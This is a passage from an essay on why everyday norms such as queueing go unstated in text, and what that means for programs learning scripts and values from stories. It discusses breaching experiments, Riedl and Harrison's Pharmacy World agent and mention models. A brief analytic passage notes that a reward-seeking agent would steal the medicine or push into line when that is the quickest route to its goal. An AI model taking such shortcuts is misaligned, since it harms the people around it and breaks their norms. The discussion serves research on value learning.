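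*Researching the Real World* (Harvey, 2012) describes an exercise in which students spent between 15 minutes and an hour behaving like lodgers in their own homes. They had to be polite, avoid personal subjects, address their relatives formally and speak only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students did not manage it. Many of the other students' families were astonished, embarrassed or angry, and asked questions such as "What's the matter?" and "Are you sick?" Most of the families did not find it funny, even after the students explained themselves.

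The students were courteous, and the same conduct from a real lodger would have drawn no comment. But their families evidently expected to be treated as family, and noticed at once when they weren't. The families didn't state this norm in the questions they asked, so a script learner with a transcript of the evening would learn that something was wrong, but not that people are supposed to be informal with their parents.

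Garfinkel had students do a milder version first, in which they only imagined being lodgers and wrote down what they saw. One student described a short, stout man who came in, kissed the writer on the cheek and asked about school. People don't normally describe their father's return from work like that. The exercise made students record details that a family member would omit, but it also left out the facts that explained them, such as that the man was the student's father.

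Other students insisted that friends explain ordinary remarks. When one friend asked, "How are you?", the student wanted to know whether this meant health, money, schoolwork or peace of mind. In the same guide's version, the friend turned red and said he had only been trying to be polite and didn't care how the student was. Here the breach did make part of a norm explicit, namely that the question is a courtesy that doesn't call for a full answer. Another friend, faced with similar questions, said, "We never talk this way, do we?"

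These exercises have no comparison groups and depend on what the students chose to report. Garfinkel called them demonstrations and aids to a "sluggish imagination". They are good evidence that people can hold a norm without ever having stated it, but they can't show how common such norms are.

Garfinkel also sent 135 students to bargain over goods with fixed prices. Many dreaded the task, then were surprised that they could sometimes get a discount. The norm against haggling had seemed secure mainly because they had never tested it. Shoppers who have never haggled will not mention that they paid the marked price, and they have no failed attempts to complain about.

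### Asking for a seat on the subway

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, studied a similar norm on the New York subway. According to Slate, he got the idea from his mother-in-law, who complained that young people no longer gave up their seats to gray-haired women. Milgram wondered what would happen if someone asked for a seat.

In *On Maintaining Urban Norms* (1978), Milgram and John Sabini report that student experimenters asked seated riders, "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" The students looked able to stand and gave no reason. The request broke an unwritten rule that seats belong to whoever takes them first, but 56% of the riders got up and another 12% moved over to make room.

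Giving a poor reason made riders less willing. When students added that they couldn't read their book standing up, only 42% of riders gave up their seats or made room. In another version, the rider first overheard two students discussing whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat, and the figure fell to 37%. Milgram and Sabini took this to mean that the plain request caught riders off guard, before they could think how to refuse. Riders may also have assumed that anyone who asked so abruptly must be ill, which the remark about the book would have ruled out.

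If Milgram and Sabini are right, riders had no refusal ready because hardly anyone asks for their seat. People get no practice defending a norm that almost no one breaks. The request was also surprisingly hard to make. When Milgram tried it himself, he struggled to get the words out, and once he had the seat, he felt he had to look unwell to justify taking it.

Some riders did put the norm into words. *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat*, a 2004 New York Times article about the study, interviews former students who took part. One of them, Dr. Carraher, asked an elderly woman for her seat. She replied that she could reasonably ask him for his seat, but that she was not going to give up hers. Another passenger lectured him on his manners. Breaking the norm drew a clearer statement of it than most people would hear in years of ordinary commuting. The article also reports an informal repeat of the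 experiment, in which 13 of 15 riders gave up their seats.

Even so, riders' accounts of their own journeys would be a poor source for this norm. Riders follow it by not asking for other people's seats, so they have nothing to describe.

### Pushing into line

Lines are a better test, because standing in one is a visible action that people can easily name. In *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines*, Milgram, Liberty, Toledo and Wackenhut (1986) had assistants cut into 129 lines in New York. *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) mentions train stations and betting shops among the locations. The intruder walked up between the third and fourth person, said, "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," and stepped in before anyone could answer. The intruder then stayed for a minute, or left sooner if someone objected.

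One intruder drew an objection in 54% of lines, and two intruders drew one in 91%, according to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* Objections included dirty looks and gestures as well as words. In some lines, an assistant was already waiting just behind where the intruder stepped in, and did not react. Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work* reports that these passive bystanders made other people less likely to protest, and that most protests came from people behind the intruder, who had lost a place.

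Across all versions of the experiment, people objected aloud in about 21% of lines. They took physical action, such as a tap on the shoulder or a push, in about 10%, and gave dirty looks or gestured in about 15%. Some spoken objections stated the rule fairly directly, such as "No way! The line's back there." Others only hinted at it, such as asking whether the intruder was waiting to buy a ticket.

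So even when someone openly broke a norm everybody there knew, nobody objected aloud in about four lines out of five. People probably still cared. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans waiting overnight for good places at a concert how they would react to various intrusions. Jarrett reports that the fans were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead, although only the second would lose them a place. The cases were imagined, and fans who have waited all night may care more than people buying train tickets. Still, people can evidently resent a breach they would not protest against.

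People react to littering in much the same way. The Psychologist describes a study by Berger and Hevenstone, in which researchers littered in public in Bern and New York. In Bern, nearly half of these acts drew some response, but only 10% led anyone to intervene directly. In New York, the figures were a third and 4%. Many people showed disapproval by shaking their heads or muttering to friends, and some tidied up.

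None of these studies tracked what the bystanders said or wrote later. Someone who says nothing about a breach in line may complain about it at dinner or post an angry comment that night, and a script learner would be more likely to see the comment than the line. A norm that nobody states on the spot may therefore still appear in text. But the studies do show that people often leave a norm unstated even when someone breaks it, and an uneventful wait is much less likely to prompt them to state it.

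### Whether the background can be written out

Garfinkel thought asking people to write everything down would not solve the problem. He had students report an ordinary conversation in two columns, with what the speakers said on the left and what they understood each other to mean on the right. In his best-known example, a husband tells his wife that their son Dana put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. The right-hand column adds that Dana is four, that his father was bringing him home from nursery school, and that he had never been able to reach the meter before.

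The students filled in the left column easily but found the right one much harder. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and detail. Finally, he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, and they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible. Each explanation they added contained new words and assumptions that also needed explaining. For example, a reader who didn't know what a parking meter is would need an explanation of the right column too.

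The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), using the example of a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer takes it for granted that the restaurant will not deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. He doesn't say any of this, and he could never list every misunderstanding he would need to rule out.

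Searle attributes people's ability to understand the order to the Background, a set of abilities, habits and ways of coping with the world. Some of these are common to all humans, such as walking and grasping, and others are local customs, such as how to open doors or use money. In Searle's view, the Background does not consist of beliefs or rules. People need it to apply any rule, which is a bigger problem for someone trying to write it out as a list of rules than the length of the list. For example, a newcomer can't learn from the rule "Wait in line" whether a person who steps away to fetch a form may return to the same place.

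One reply is that a learner doesn't need the whole background, only the norms relevant to its task. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who has worked on teaching norms to machines through stories, makes a modest claim of this kind in a 2016 Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. He says his method is best for robots that have a limited purpose but need to deal with people to achieve it. A robot that collects prescriptions must know about lines, payment and other customers' privacy, but not about funeral customs.

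The reply is a good answer to the demand for a complete list. A human waiter needs no rule against encasing steaks in concrete, because no waiter would consider it. But the number of rules a learner needs depends on which actions it might try, and a program that searches for the easiest way to finish a task may try things that no person would. Deciding which norms are relevant also takes the same background knowledge that people have trouble stating. For example, if a customer collapses in line at a pharmacy, the relevant norm is about helping the customer, not about prescriptions.

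Garfinkel and Searle are probably right that nobody can write out everything. The more pressing problem for a script learner is that people leave out even the short, easily stated rules that matter for its task, such as "Go to the back of the line," which is far simpler than anything in Garfinkel's right-hand column.

### Where people do state norms

Many texts include explicit norms. Businesses put up signs showing where the line starts, etiquette writers explain how to behave at weddings, and parents tell children not to push. These are exceptions to the idea that norms go unstated, but people mostly state a norm when they expect someone to break it or when someone just has.

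Stories for children often state norms because children don't yet know them. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, points out that many children's books and television shows teach what to expect in common situations, such as a visit to the doctor or the first day of school. *Learning Norms from Stories* describes programs trained on the American comic strip Goofus and Gallant to tell acceptable behavior from unacceptable. In the strip, one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well in the same situation. The strip is unusually helpful because it shows good conduct and labels it as good, even when that conduct is too ordinary to appear in a story for adults.

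Adults also state norms that are weakening or that many people ignore. Milgram's mother-in-law complained about seats because she thought the custom was dying out. In a recent field study in Milan, described in Nautilus' *Seeing a superhero on the subway makes people more likely to surrender*, a woman who appeared to be pregnant boarded crowded subway cars. Passengers offered her a seat in 38% of the ordinary trials, compared with over 67% when someone dressed as Batman was in the car. Almost everyone knows this norm, but passengers can't count on others to follow it, so transit companies have a reason to put up signs about it.

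Old etiquette books suggest that norms can drop out of text as they become better established. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias compared European books of manners from the Middle Ages onward. Early ones told adult readers not to blow their noses on the tablecloth. Later books left out much advice of this kind, and Elias thought readers had come to take it for granted. But he also argued that people had become more embarrassed about bodily functions, which would have made writers reluctant to mention them. The change is therefore consistent with the argument from predictability but does not prove it.

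People thus probably state a norm most often when breaches are common enough to be a nuisance but rare enough that people still mind them. When nobody breaks a norm, people have no reason to complain or put up a sign about it. A pharmacy may have a notice asking customers to stand behind a line on the floor, but probably not one asking them not to take medicine out of other people's bags.

This pattern can mislead a program that counts events, because text may over-report breaches and under-report compliance, much as people write more about being late than about being on time. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers push into the queue on 10 of every 1,000 trips to a shop. If people describe half of those incidents but only about one in 200 of the trips on which everyone waited properly, there will be five accounts of pushing in and about five of waiting. A program that treated these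 counts as frequencies would estimate that customers push in on about half of all trips.

Such a program would be wrong about how often people push in, but it could still learn the norm from the accounts. Someone who writes "Some idiot cut in front of me" both describes a breach and condemns it. A program that picks up on the condemnation can infer that people are supposed to wait their turn. For norms that people break, complaints may therefore be a better source than descriptions of uneventful trips. Researchers have also asked people directly what is acceptable and gathered the answers into large datasets.

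### A robot collects a prescription

Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison have tried to use stories about routine tasks to teach machines norms. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors the ones that earn the most reward. If the program earns a reward only for bringing home medicine, it will tend to steal the medicine, since that takes the fewest actions. Harrison and Riedl wanted the rewards to come from stories, so that the program would behave more like the people in them.

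Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, describe a test of the method in a simple simulated town called Pharmacy World. The system works as follows:

1. It combines the stories about a task into a plot graph, which records the events, the order they must follow and which ones never occur together. For this test, Harrison and Riedl wrote the graph by hand.
2. It lists every story that the graph allows, which came to 213 in Pharmacy World.
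3. It gives the program, or agent, a reward whenever an action moves it to the next event in one of these stories. The reward is 10 multiplied by the share of stories that include the event.
4. It subtracts one point for each move that doesn't advance a story.

After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the medicine and went home. If it failed to get a prescription at either the clinic or the doctor's office, it bought a weaker drug that didn't require one. It never stole, even though stealing was possible and quicker.

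However, neither Harrison and Riedl's graph nor the actions they describe include standing in line. Pharmacy World is deliberately simple, so the step may be missing only because the simulation had no other customers. But we can use their scoring rule to work out what would happen in a version with a line.

Suppose waiting in line takes five moves after the agent joins it, while pushing in takes one. Suppose the plot graph also treats queueing as optional, so the agent earns the same rewards for buying the medicine and going home whether or not it queues. These figures are invented, but the scoring method is Harrison and Riedl's.

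| Share of stories that mention queueing | Points for joining the line | Points for waiting | Total for queueing | Total for pushing in | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +9 | −5 | +4 | −1 | To queue |
| 25% | +2.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −1 | To push in |
| None | −1 | −5 | −6 | −1 | To push in |

The agent queues only if more than 40% of the stories mention queuing, regardless of whether people in the storytellers' society actually queue. If every customer waits in line but only 25% of storytellers say so, the agent learns to push in.

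Harrison and Riedl weight events in this way because they expect storytellers to include important events more often. Gordon and Van Durme challenged a similar assumption, that frequency in text indicates truth or typicality. Harrison and Riedl's expectation holds for buying the medicine, the point of the trip, but a norm can be important to everyone in the shop and still seem too obvious to mention.

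The outcome for rare mentions could be worse than the table suggests. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes Quixote, a fuller version of the system that reads stories written by crowdworkers. It groups similar sentences into events and discards any sentence that fits no group. If only one or two writers mention the line, Quixote may discard their sentences, and queueing then earns no reward. Pooling more stories helps only if enough writers mention the line.

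If the graph instead makes queueing compulsory, an agent that skips it stops advancing through the story and loses the later rewards too, so it has a much stronger reason to wait. An event is more likely to be made compulsory if nearly every storyteller mentions it.

The method also handles theft better than queueing because stealing the medicine is an alternative to buying it, while queueing is an extra step. A storyteller who says that John bought the medicine has ruled out theft without mentioning it. But the storyteller can go straight from "John went to the pharmacy" to "John bought the medicine", and the story still makes sense without the queue. This difference has little to do with how serious stealing and jumping the queue are.

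Harrison and Riedl write that authors may skip steps that "they feel are obvious", so their agent uses reinforcement learning to fill in what is missing. This works well for physical steps. If a story says that John went into a store, the agent can discover that it must first walk to the store, because it can't get inside any other way. But the agent looks for the most efficient route from one event to the next, and the most efficient route to the counter goes past everyone waiting in line. In Charniak's terms, the agent can learn a strict order from its environment but needs people to teach it a regulatory one.

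Riedl is more optimistic about what happens in practice. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he says that people who write very simple stories for the system do include good conduct: their characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal. In one of his examples, John stands in line to see a bank teller. If most writers include this step, the agent will learn to queue. But Riedl doesn't say how often writers mention such conduct. His writers had also been asked for literal, step-by-step stories, and the argument from predictability is weakest for those.

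He also says in the interview that a system reading all of a society's fiction would pick out the values that appear "over and over and over again". *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, published the same year, gives a reason to doubt this. Riedl notes there that a news report of a bank robbery includes only what set that robbery apart from others. A program that read only such reports would never learn what all bank robberies have in common. He suggests using crowdsourced stories, because writers can be asked for typical ones, and inferring the usual course of events from stories about exceptions, as Gordon and Schubert did.

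*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Riedl and Harrison's paper on the project, proposes that a machine that can understand stories could learn the values "tacitly held" by the culture they come from. This is hard to reconcile with Riedl's observation that storytellers leave shared knowledge unstated and that values "are rarely made explicit". The two claims can both be true if the machine understands stories about as well as people do, which Riedl says it will probably need to. A system that only counts events cannot see that John waited his turn, as a reader who already knows about lines can.

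Even a system that learns to queue may not have learned a norm. A forum post about the paper quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote has not learned "do not steal", but "simply prefers to not steal" after reading the stories. In the calculation above, if 90% of stories mention queueing, the agent waits when the line takes five moves but pushes in when it takes more than ten, because waiting then loses more reward than it gains. People also lose patience with long lines, but they usually leave or complain, and they know that pushing in would still be wrong.

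*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) questions whether stories contain enough detail to describe behavior as sophisticated as driving a car. Drivers constantly make small adjustments for one another, and few people would mention these in a story.

A later system from Riedl's group is designed to infer details that the storyteller left out. In *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), the agent infers a network of facts about the people, places and things in the story's world, then rewards itself for making its own surroundings more like that world. Peng and colleagues assume that storytellers omit details their audience can reconstruct, so they do not treat a story as a complete list of steps. But if a storyteller never mentions the line at the pharmacy, the agent will wait in it only if the system can infer that there was one.

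## Inferring unstated facts with a model of what writers omit

A program reading stories about a pharmacy could infer that there was a line if it had information about what kinds of facts storytellers leave out. Researchers at Oregon State University tried to provide this information with a mention model, which describes how writers choose the facts they state. They tested it mainly on news stories about football games, people's nationalities and hijacked ships. These involve fewer facts than a shopping trip, but the same reasoning applies to routines.

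### Missing at random

Statisticians often work with incomplete records, and their methods depend on why the gaps are there. Doppa, Sorower and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via Implicit Mention Models*, describe three possibilities:

- Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the contents, as when a clerk loses every tenth form.
- Data are missing at random if a gap may depend on the facts in the record but not on the missing fact itself. For example, a doctor may skip a test because earlier results made it unnecessary.
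- Data are missing not at random if a gap depends on the missing fact itself, as when people with high incomes refuse to state them.

Assuming that facts are missing at random is convenient because a program can then fill each gap from similar, complete records. Writers break this assumption when they leave out a fact because readers would expect it. One news story described Ahmed Said Khadr as "an Egyptian-born Canadian". If Khadr had been born in Canada, the reporter would probably have simply called him a Canadian.

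In *Towards Learning Rules from Natural Texts*, Doppa, NasrEsfahani and colleagues (2010) searched 248 documents about people and organizations for birthplaces and found only 23. Fourteen of these contradicted what a reader would have assumed, and the other nine were in biographical pieces such as obituaries. A program that assumed the unstated birthplaces were like the stated ones would conclude that most people were born somewhere a reader would not expect.

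### The writer's rules

Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011), in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, assume that a writer and reader share some general knowledge, and that the writer follows three rules:

1. State true facts and no false ones.
2. Leave out a fact if the reader will infer it from what the text already states.
3. If the text would otherwise lead the reader to a false conclusion, state a fact that prevents it.

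In one example, a reporter writes that Denver's victory was surprising because Kansas City had a big lead "on the road". The sentence gives the winner and the away team. By the second rule, the reporter can leave out that Kansas City lost and that Denver was at home, since any football fan will infer both.

The second rule is essentially Grice's maxim of quantity. Grice did not discuss the third, which Sorower and colleagues derive from his requirement that speakers be truthful. The third rule explains why the reporter called Khadr a Canadian. A reader who learned only that he was born in Egypt would take him for an Egyptian. Naming his actual citizenship prevents this mistake because most people have only one, and it is more natural than writing "an Egyptian-born non-Egyptian".

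No writer follows these rules perfectly, and they can conflict. Taken literally, the first would require a writer to state every true fact, including those that the second says to leave out. Sorower and colleagues therefore express the rules in Markov logic, a system that gives each rule a weight. A possible state of affairs, ω, can break a rule, but this makes it less probable:

P(ω) ∝ exp(Σ wⱼ × I[rule *j* holds in ω])

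Here *wⱼ* is the weight of rule *j*, and I is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. If two states of affairs differ only in that one breaks a rule of weight *w* and the other keeps it, the one that keeps it is e^*w* times as probable.

For example, suppose a story says that a man was born in Egypt but doesn't mention his citizenship, which must be either Egyptian or Canadian. Suppose also that we give made-up weights of 1 to the rule that people are citizens of the country where they were born, and 2 to the rule that writers mention citizenship when the birthplace would mislead readers. Both rules hold if he is Egyptian, and both fail if he is Canadian, because he would then be an exception that the writer didn't mention. The odds that he is Egyptian are therefore e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. Without the rule about writers, the odds would be e to 1, a probability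 of 73%.

The program has to learn both the facts about the world and the habits of writers, although it sees only what writers state. It does so as follows:

1. It proposes general rules, such as "if one team lost, the other won", by looking for facts that tend to appear together in the stories. It keeps those with enough support.
2. For each rule, it adds a matching rule about writers, such as "if the story names the loser, it will not name the winner".
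3. Using its current weights, it estimates the probability of each unstated fact.
4. It adjusts the weights to fit the stated facts and these estimates as well as possible.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the weights settle, which took two or three rounds on the news stories.

The repeated steps are a standard method called expectation maximization. They can reduce a useless rule's weight to zero, but they can't add a rule that the program didn't propose at the start. This matters for unstated steps because if the program's texts never mention undoing a seat belt, it has no basis for proposing a rule that includes that step.

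### Football and citizenship

Sorower and colleagues compared their mention model with a baseline that also used expectation maximization but treated unstated facts as missing at random. Both programs trained on facts that software had extracted from news reports about 56 usable American football games. The test set was 55 games from the 2010 season, and none of the stories about them stated both halves of any rule. The mention model completed every game that a program with the correct rules could have completed, while the baseline completed half of those games.

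For a second test, the researchers made artificial reports by deleting facts from a database of real games. Even when the training reports contained only 42% of the facts and none was complete, the program filled in 41% of similarly incomplete games without a mistake. But not all its rules were right. One was that the home team always wins, when it is only more likely to win.

Sorower and colleagues also checked whether the facts that reporters omitted were missing at random. In the 56 training games, 57% of the records named the winner or the loser but not both, compared with an expected 50% if reporters decided on each fact independently. They took this as evidence against missing at random, but it is evidence only against independent decisions. A reporter who tossed a coin to decide which one to name would always name exactly one, even though the choice would not depend on the facts.

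An earlier version of the work had a less favorable result. In *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via a Probabilistic Mention Model*, Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues trained both programs on two sets of games and tested them on 100 artificial reports. After training on 56 carefully extracted games, the mention model completed every game that could be completed, while the baseline completed 6%. But after training on 203 games extracted less thoroughly, the baseline completed 25.6% and the mention model only 10%. Sorower and colleagues believe many gaps in the larger set arose because the software missed facts that were in the stories. The mention model would have treated these errors as deliberate omissions by the writer.

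The third data set covered people's birthplaces and citizenships. Articles mentioned citizenship 583 times but birthplace only 25 times, and gave both for the same person only six times. The table shows the probability that each program gave the answer that Sorower and colleagues counted as correct, for these articles and the stories about hijacked ships.

| Fact missing from the story | Missing-at-random baseline | Mention model |
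|---|---|---|
| Person's citizenship | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Person's birthplace | 0.565 | 1.000 |
| Country of the ship's owner | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Country of the ship's flag | 0.519 | 1.000 |

A probability of 1.000 is too high for birthplaces, because some people are born abroad and reporters don't always say so. Reporters may also leave out a birthplace because they don't know it or because nobody cares. The three rules cover only omissions that readers can fill in, so the model counts every other omission as evidence that the expected fact is true.

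### Hijacked ships

News stories about hijacked ships show most clearly how much an inference depends on why writers omit a fact. Sorower and colleagues collected 41 stories about ships hijacked by Somali pirates and checked each for the country of the ship's owner and the country whose flag it flew. Twenty-five stories gave only one of these. Sixteen gave both, and in 14 of those the two countries were different.

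A program that used only the complete records would find that the owner's country and the flag country differ for 14 of 16 ships, or 88%. But if reporters name both countries whenever the two differ, and readers otherwise assume that they match, then the 25 stories that name one country are all about ships whose countries match. Adding the two matching ships from the complete records gives a match for 27 of 41 ships, or 66%.

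The counts alone can't show which conclusion is right, because both explanations in the table would produce exactly the counts found in the stories: 14 ships with two different countries named, two with the same country named twice, and 25 with only one country named.

| | Reporters ignore whether the countries match | Reporters always name both if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ships whose countries match | About 5 | 27 |
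| Ships whose countries differ | About 36 | 14 |
| Chance of naming both if they match | 39% | 7% |
| Chance of naming both if they differ | 39% | 100% |

Many explanations between these two would fit equally well. Doppa and colleagues point out that no statistical test can determine in general whether data are missing at random. Someone has to look up the missing facts or have another reason to trust an assumption about writers.

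Sorower and colleagues do not describe checking the 25 ships against a shipping register, so the mention model's perfect score seems to show that it learned to apply the assumption about reporters, not that the assumption was true. Most of the 41 ships would match only if at least 19 of those 25 did.

There is also a reason to doubt the assumption. Doppa and colleagues remark that many ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. A reporter could not count on readers who know this to infer the flag from the owner, and might name only one country because the other didn't matter to the story.

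### Counting silence as agreement

Sorower and colleagues' method is slow because its computation time grows exponentially with the number of related facts. They could not apply it to the events of a hijacking, which involved more than ten kinds of fact. Everyday routines usually involve even more, so the method would be harder to apply to them.

Doppa and colleagues use a quicker method that changes only how a program counts evidence for a rule. Suppose the rule is that citizens of a country were born there. Conservative scoring uses only the people for whom both facts are stated:

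confidence = people who fit the rule ÷ people whose birthplace is stated

Aggressive scoring counts everyone who doesn't contradict the rule as supporting it:

confidence = (people who fit the rule + people whose birthplace is unstated) ÷ all the people

Each formula covers only people whose citizenship the text gives. For the articles about people, conservative scoring gave the rule a confidence of 0.675 and aggressive scoring gave it 0.993. Doppa and colleagues used Wikipedia to put the true figure above 0.97, so aggressive scoring came much closer.

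Aggressive scoring also did better on the events of a hijacking, which are the closest thing in these studies to the steps of a routine. Doppa and colleagues compiled summaries of 35 hijackings from 101 stories, with 13 kinds of event such as attacks, captures and negotiations. They trained the program on 25 hijackings and had it predict missing events in the other ten. For example, if a story said that pirates had captured a ship, the program should infer that they had attacked it. Aggressive scoring was right 96% of the time, compared with 72% for conservative scoring and 58% for a standard method that assumes data are missing at random. The differences are large, though the exact figures could easily change because there were only ten test cases.

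The error in aggressive scoring depends on how often writers report exceptions. If *p* is the true share of cases that fit a rule and *m* is the chance that a writer mentions an exception, the expected score is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

If writers mention every exception, *m* is 1 and the score is correct. Suppose customers wait their turn on 90% of trips to a shop, and writers report half the cases of pushing in. The score is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if writers never mention exceptions, the score is 100% whatever the true figure is.

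Loizos Michael's *Reading Between the Lines* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that writers try to be helpful. Michael treats a text as a partial view of a hidden event. The event is a list of facts, each true or false, and the writer replaces some of these values with "don't know". A program has access only to the writer's version, so it cannot check directly whether its rules are true, only how often they contradict the text.

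Michael's theorem, which he first proved in *Learning from Partial Observations*, gives a condition under which a rule that rarely contradicts the texts is also rarely wrong about the actual events. Roughly, if a rule's mistake has probability η of showing up as a contradiction in the text, then keeping the rule's contradiction rate below η × ε keeps its error rate below ε. If η is 0.1, for example, a rule that contradicts fewer than 0.5% of texts will be wrong in fewer than 5% of the actual events. The theorem holds for any pattern of omissions as long as η is above zero and the author states nothing false. If η is zero, a rule can be wrong every time without contradicting any text.

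### From facts to routines

The same research group applied the idea to household tasks in *Learning Scripts as Hidden Markov Models* (Orr, Tadepalli and colleagues, 2018), which represents a task as a chain of steps that a program can't observe directly. For example, someone who answers the doorbell may hear it, walk to the door, open it and let the visitor in. A person describing the task either writes a sentence about a step or leaves it out, and the program learns a separate probability of omission for each step.

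Orr and colleagues tested the program on 84 tasks from OMICS, the website that collected household knowledge for robots. The descriptions averaged 3.8 steps, while the program found an average of 21.7 kinds of event per task. They removed one random step from each test description, and the program guessed the missing step correctly 46% of the time. A similar program that did not allow for unstated steps was right 42% of the time, and one that always guessed the most common remaining step was right 27% of the time.

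Allowing for omissions therefore helped a little. But the researchers removed only steps that a person had written down, so the test can't show whether the program would find a step that nobody mentions.

If only some descriptions mention a step, the program must also infer whether the other people skipped it or just left it out. Because the program favors simple charts with few routes between steps, it will tend to infer that everyone took the step. This is reasonable for opening the door but not for looking through the peephole, which some people skip.

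Earlier methods of this kind depended on assumptions about the structure of the chain, such as that it never returns to an earlier step. The method in *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (Perets, Kozdoba and Mannor, 2022) does without these assumptions and, under some conditions, recovers the process as well as if the positions of the gaps were known. That could help with activities with repeated steps, such as finding one item after another in a supermarket. But a program can't identify a missing step from its position alone if no description ever includes it.

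### When silence has two explanations

The hardest case is a step that nobody mentions. Let *r* be the share of people who take a step, *a* the chance that someone who takes it says so, and *b* the chance that someone who doesn't take it remarks on that. Then:

- share of descriptions that mention the step = *r* × *a*
- share that remark on its absence = (1 − *r*) × *b*

All other descriptions mention neither the step nor its absence. If both shares are zero, *r* could be 100%, with nobody bothering to mention the step, or 0%, with nobody bothering to mention its absence.

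None of the 86 crowdsourced stories about flying mentions undoing a seat belt, and presumably none mentions singing to the cabin crew. The table shows why stories omit both the routine action and the unusual one.

| | Undoing the seat belt | Singing to the cabin crew |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who do it | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Chance of a mention if a passenger does it | Very low | High |
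| Chance of a remark if a passenger doesn't | High | Very low |
| Mentions to expect in 86 stories | Few or none | Few or none |

Aggressive scoring would give 100% confidence to the rule that passengers sing to the crew, because no story contradicts it. In Michael's terms, η is zero for this rule, since no writer says "I didn't sing to the crew." Conservative scoring would avoid this mistake, but we couldn't use it to infer anything about the seat belt.

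Doppa and colleagues (2010) list three ways for a program to interpret a fact's absence from a text: the fact is false, it is obvious, or it was omitted at random. They suggest the first interpretation for directories, where a missing entry usually means there is nothing to list. If a story about a flight mentions neither singing nor a seat belt, a reader should infer that the passenger didn't sing but did wear a seat belt. People make these inferences correctly because they already know what happens on planes, knowledge that a script learner lacks.

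### Mentions, complaints and pictures

Further evidence can separate a step that everyone takes from one that nobody takes. Even one mention shows that the step is possible and gives the program a name for it. A low count could still mean that few people take the step or that few mention it, so it may help to look at what else is in the accounts that mention it. The step is probably common if it appears only in very detailed accounts, next to other dull steps, but it probably stood out if it also appears in short ones. Emphasis suggests that the step was unusual, as the rational speech act model predicts.

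Reports of breaches are stronger evidence because they reveal what people expect, as do the indirect traces that Gordon and Van Durme proposed looking for. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 accounts of trips to a pharmacy include three complaints about someone pushing in and no mention of anyone waiting. Conservative scoring would imply that customers never wait their turn, since all three stated cases are breaches. Aggressive scoring would imply that they waited on the other 97 trips. The complaints show that writers find pushing in worth reporting, which makes it more reasonable to assume that those 97 trips were orderly. At a bus stop where everyone pushes and nobody minds, there would be no complaints, and aggressive scoring would wrongly imply that everyone waited their turn.

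A program can also look for the missing facts in images. In *Stating the Obvious*, Yatskar, Ordonez and Farhadi (2016) used 300,000 images in which people had outlined and labeled 80 kinds of objects. Their program compared the positions of the outlines. For example, if one object lay entirely inside another's outline, the program recorded that the second "holds" the first. It then ranked these relations by how much more often they occurred than chance would predict. The program found, for instance, that a bed can hold a dog and a bowl can hold broccoli.

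Only four of the 100 top-ranked relations were among the facts about location in ConceptNet, a large collection of general knowledge. Crowdworkers rated the relations, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The top fifth scored above 0.63, compared with 0.225 for relations chosen at random. The program also compared the outlines with the images' captions and learned that a knife on a cake usually means someone is cutting it. In all, Yatskar and colleagues extracted about 16,000 statements.

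An object missing from these images' labels is more likely to have been absent than one missing from a story, because labelers had to mark ordinary objects as well as interesting ones. They would outline a fork even if no caption mentioned it. But photographers choose what to photograph, and the labels cover only 80 kinds of object. A still image also rarely shows the order of steps. Film of passengers leaving their seats would answer the seat belt question, because it would show nearly all of them undoing their belts and few, if any, singing.

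Film is less useful for learning norms. A camera in a pharmacy might show that almost every customer waits in line and looks at a phone while waiting, but not that only waiting in line is required.

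## Instructions and tasks that draw out unstated steps

A statistical model cannot find a step that nobody mentions, so some researchers have tried to get people to mention more. They have changed the instructions for describing an activity, set tasks that require a complete description, and asked people directly what behavior they consider acceptable.

### Telling people what to include

Image captions are a good test of instructions because researchers can give many people the same pictures and see what each instruction adds. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues study four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of captions: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. Grice's maxim of quantity predicts most of these omissions. "A group of cats" usually works as well as "six cats",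 and someone describing a photo of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that there are no parrots.

Kamath and colleagues looked for this information in four collections. LAION contains about two billion images from the web with the descriptions people gave them there. Crowdworkers wrote the captions in COCO. The other two collections are the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, models that answer questions about images. The researchers searched for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then checked a sample by hand, because a keyword can have another meaning, as in "jeans under $25", where "under" refers to price rather than position. The table shows the estimated share of texts that convey each kind of information.

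| Collection | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
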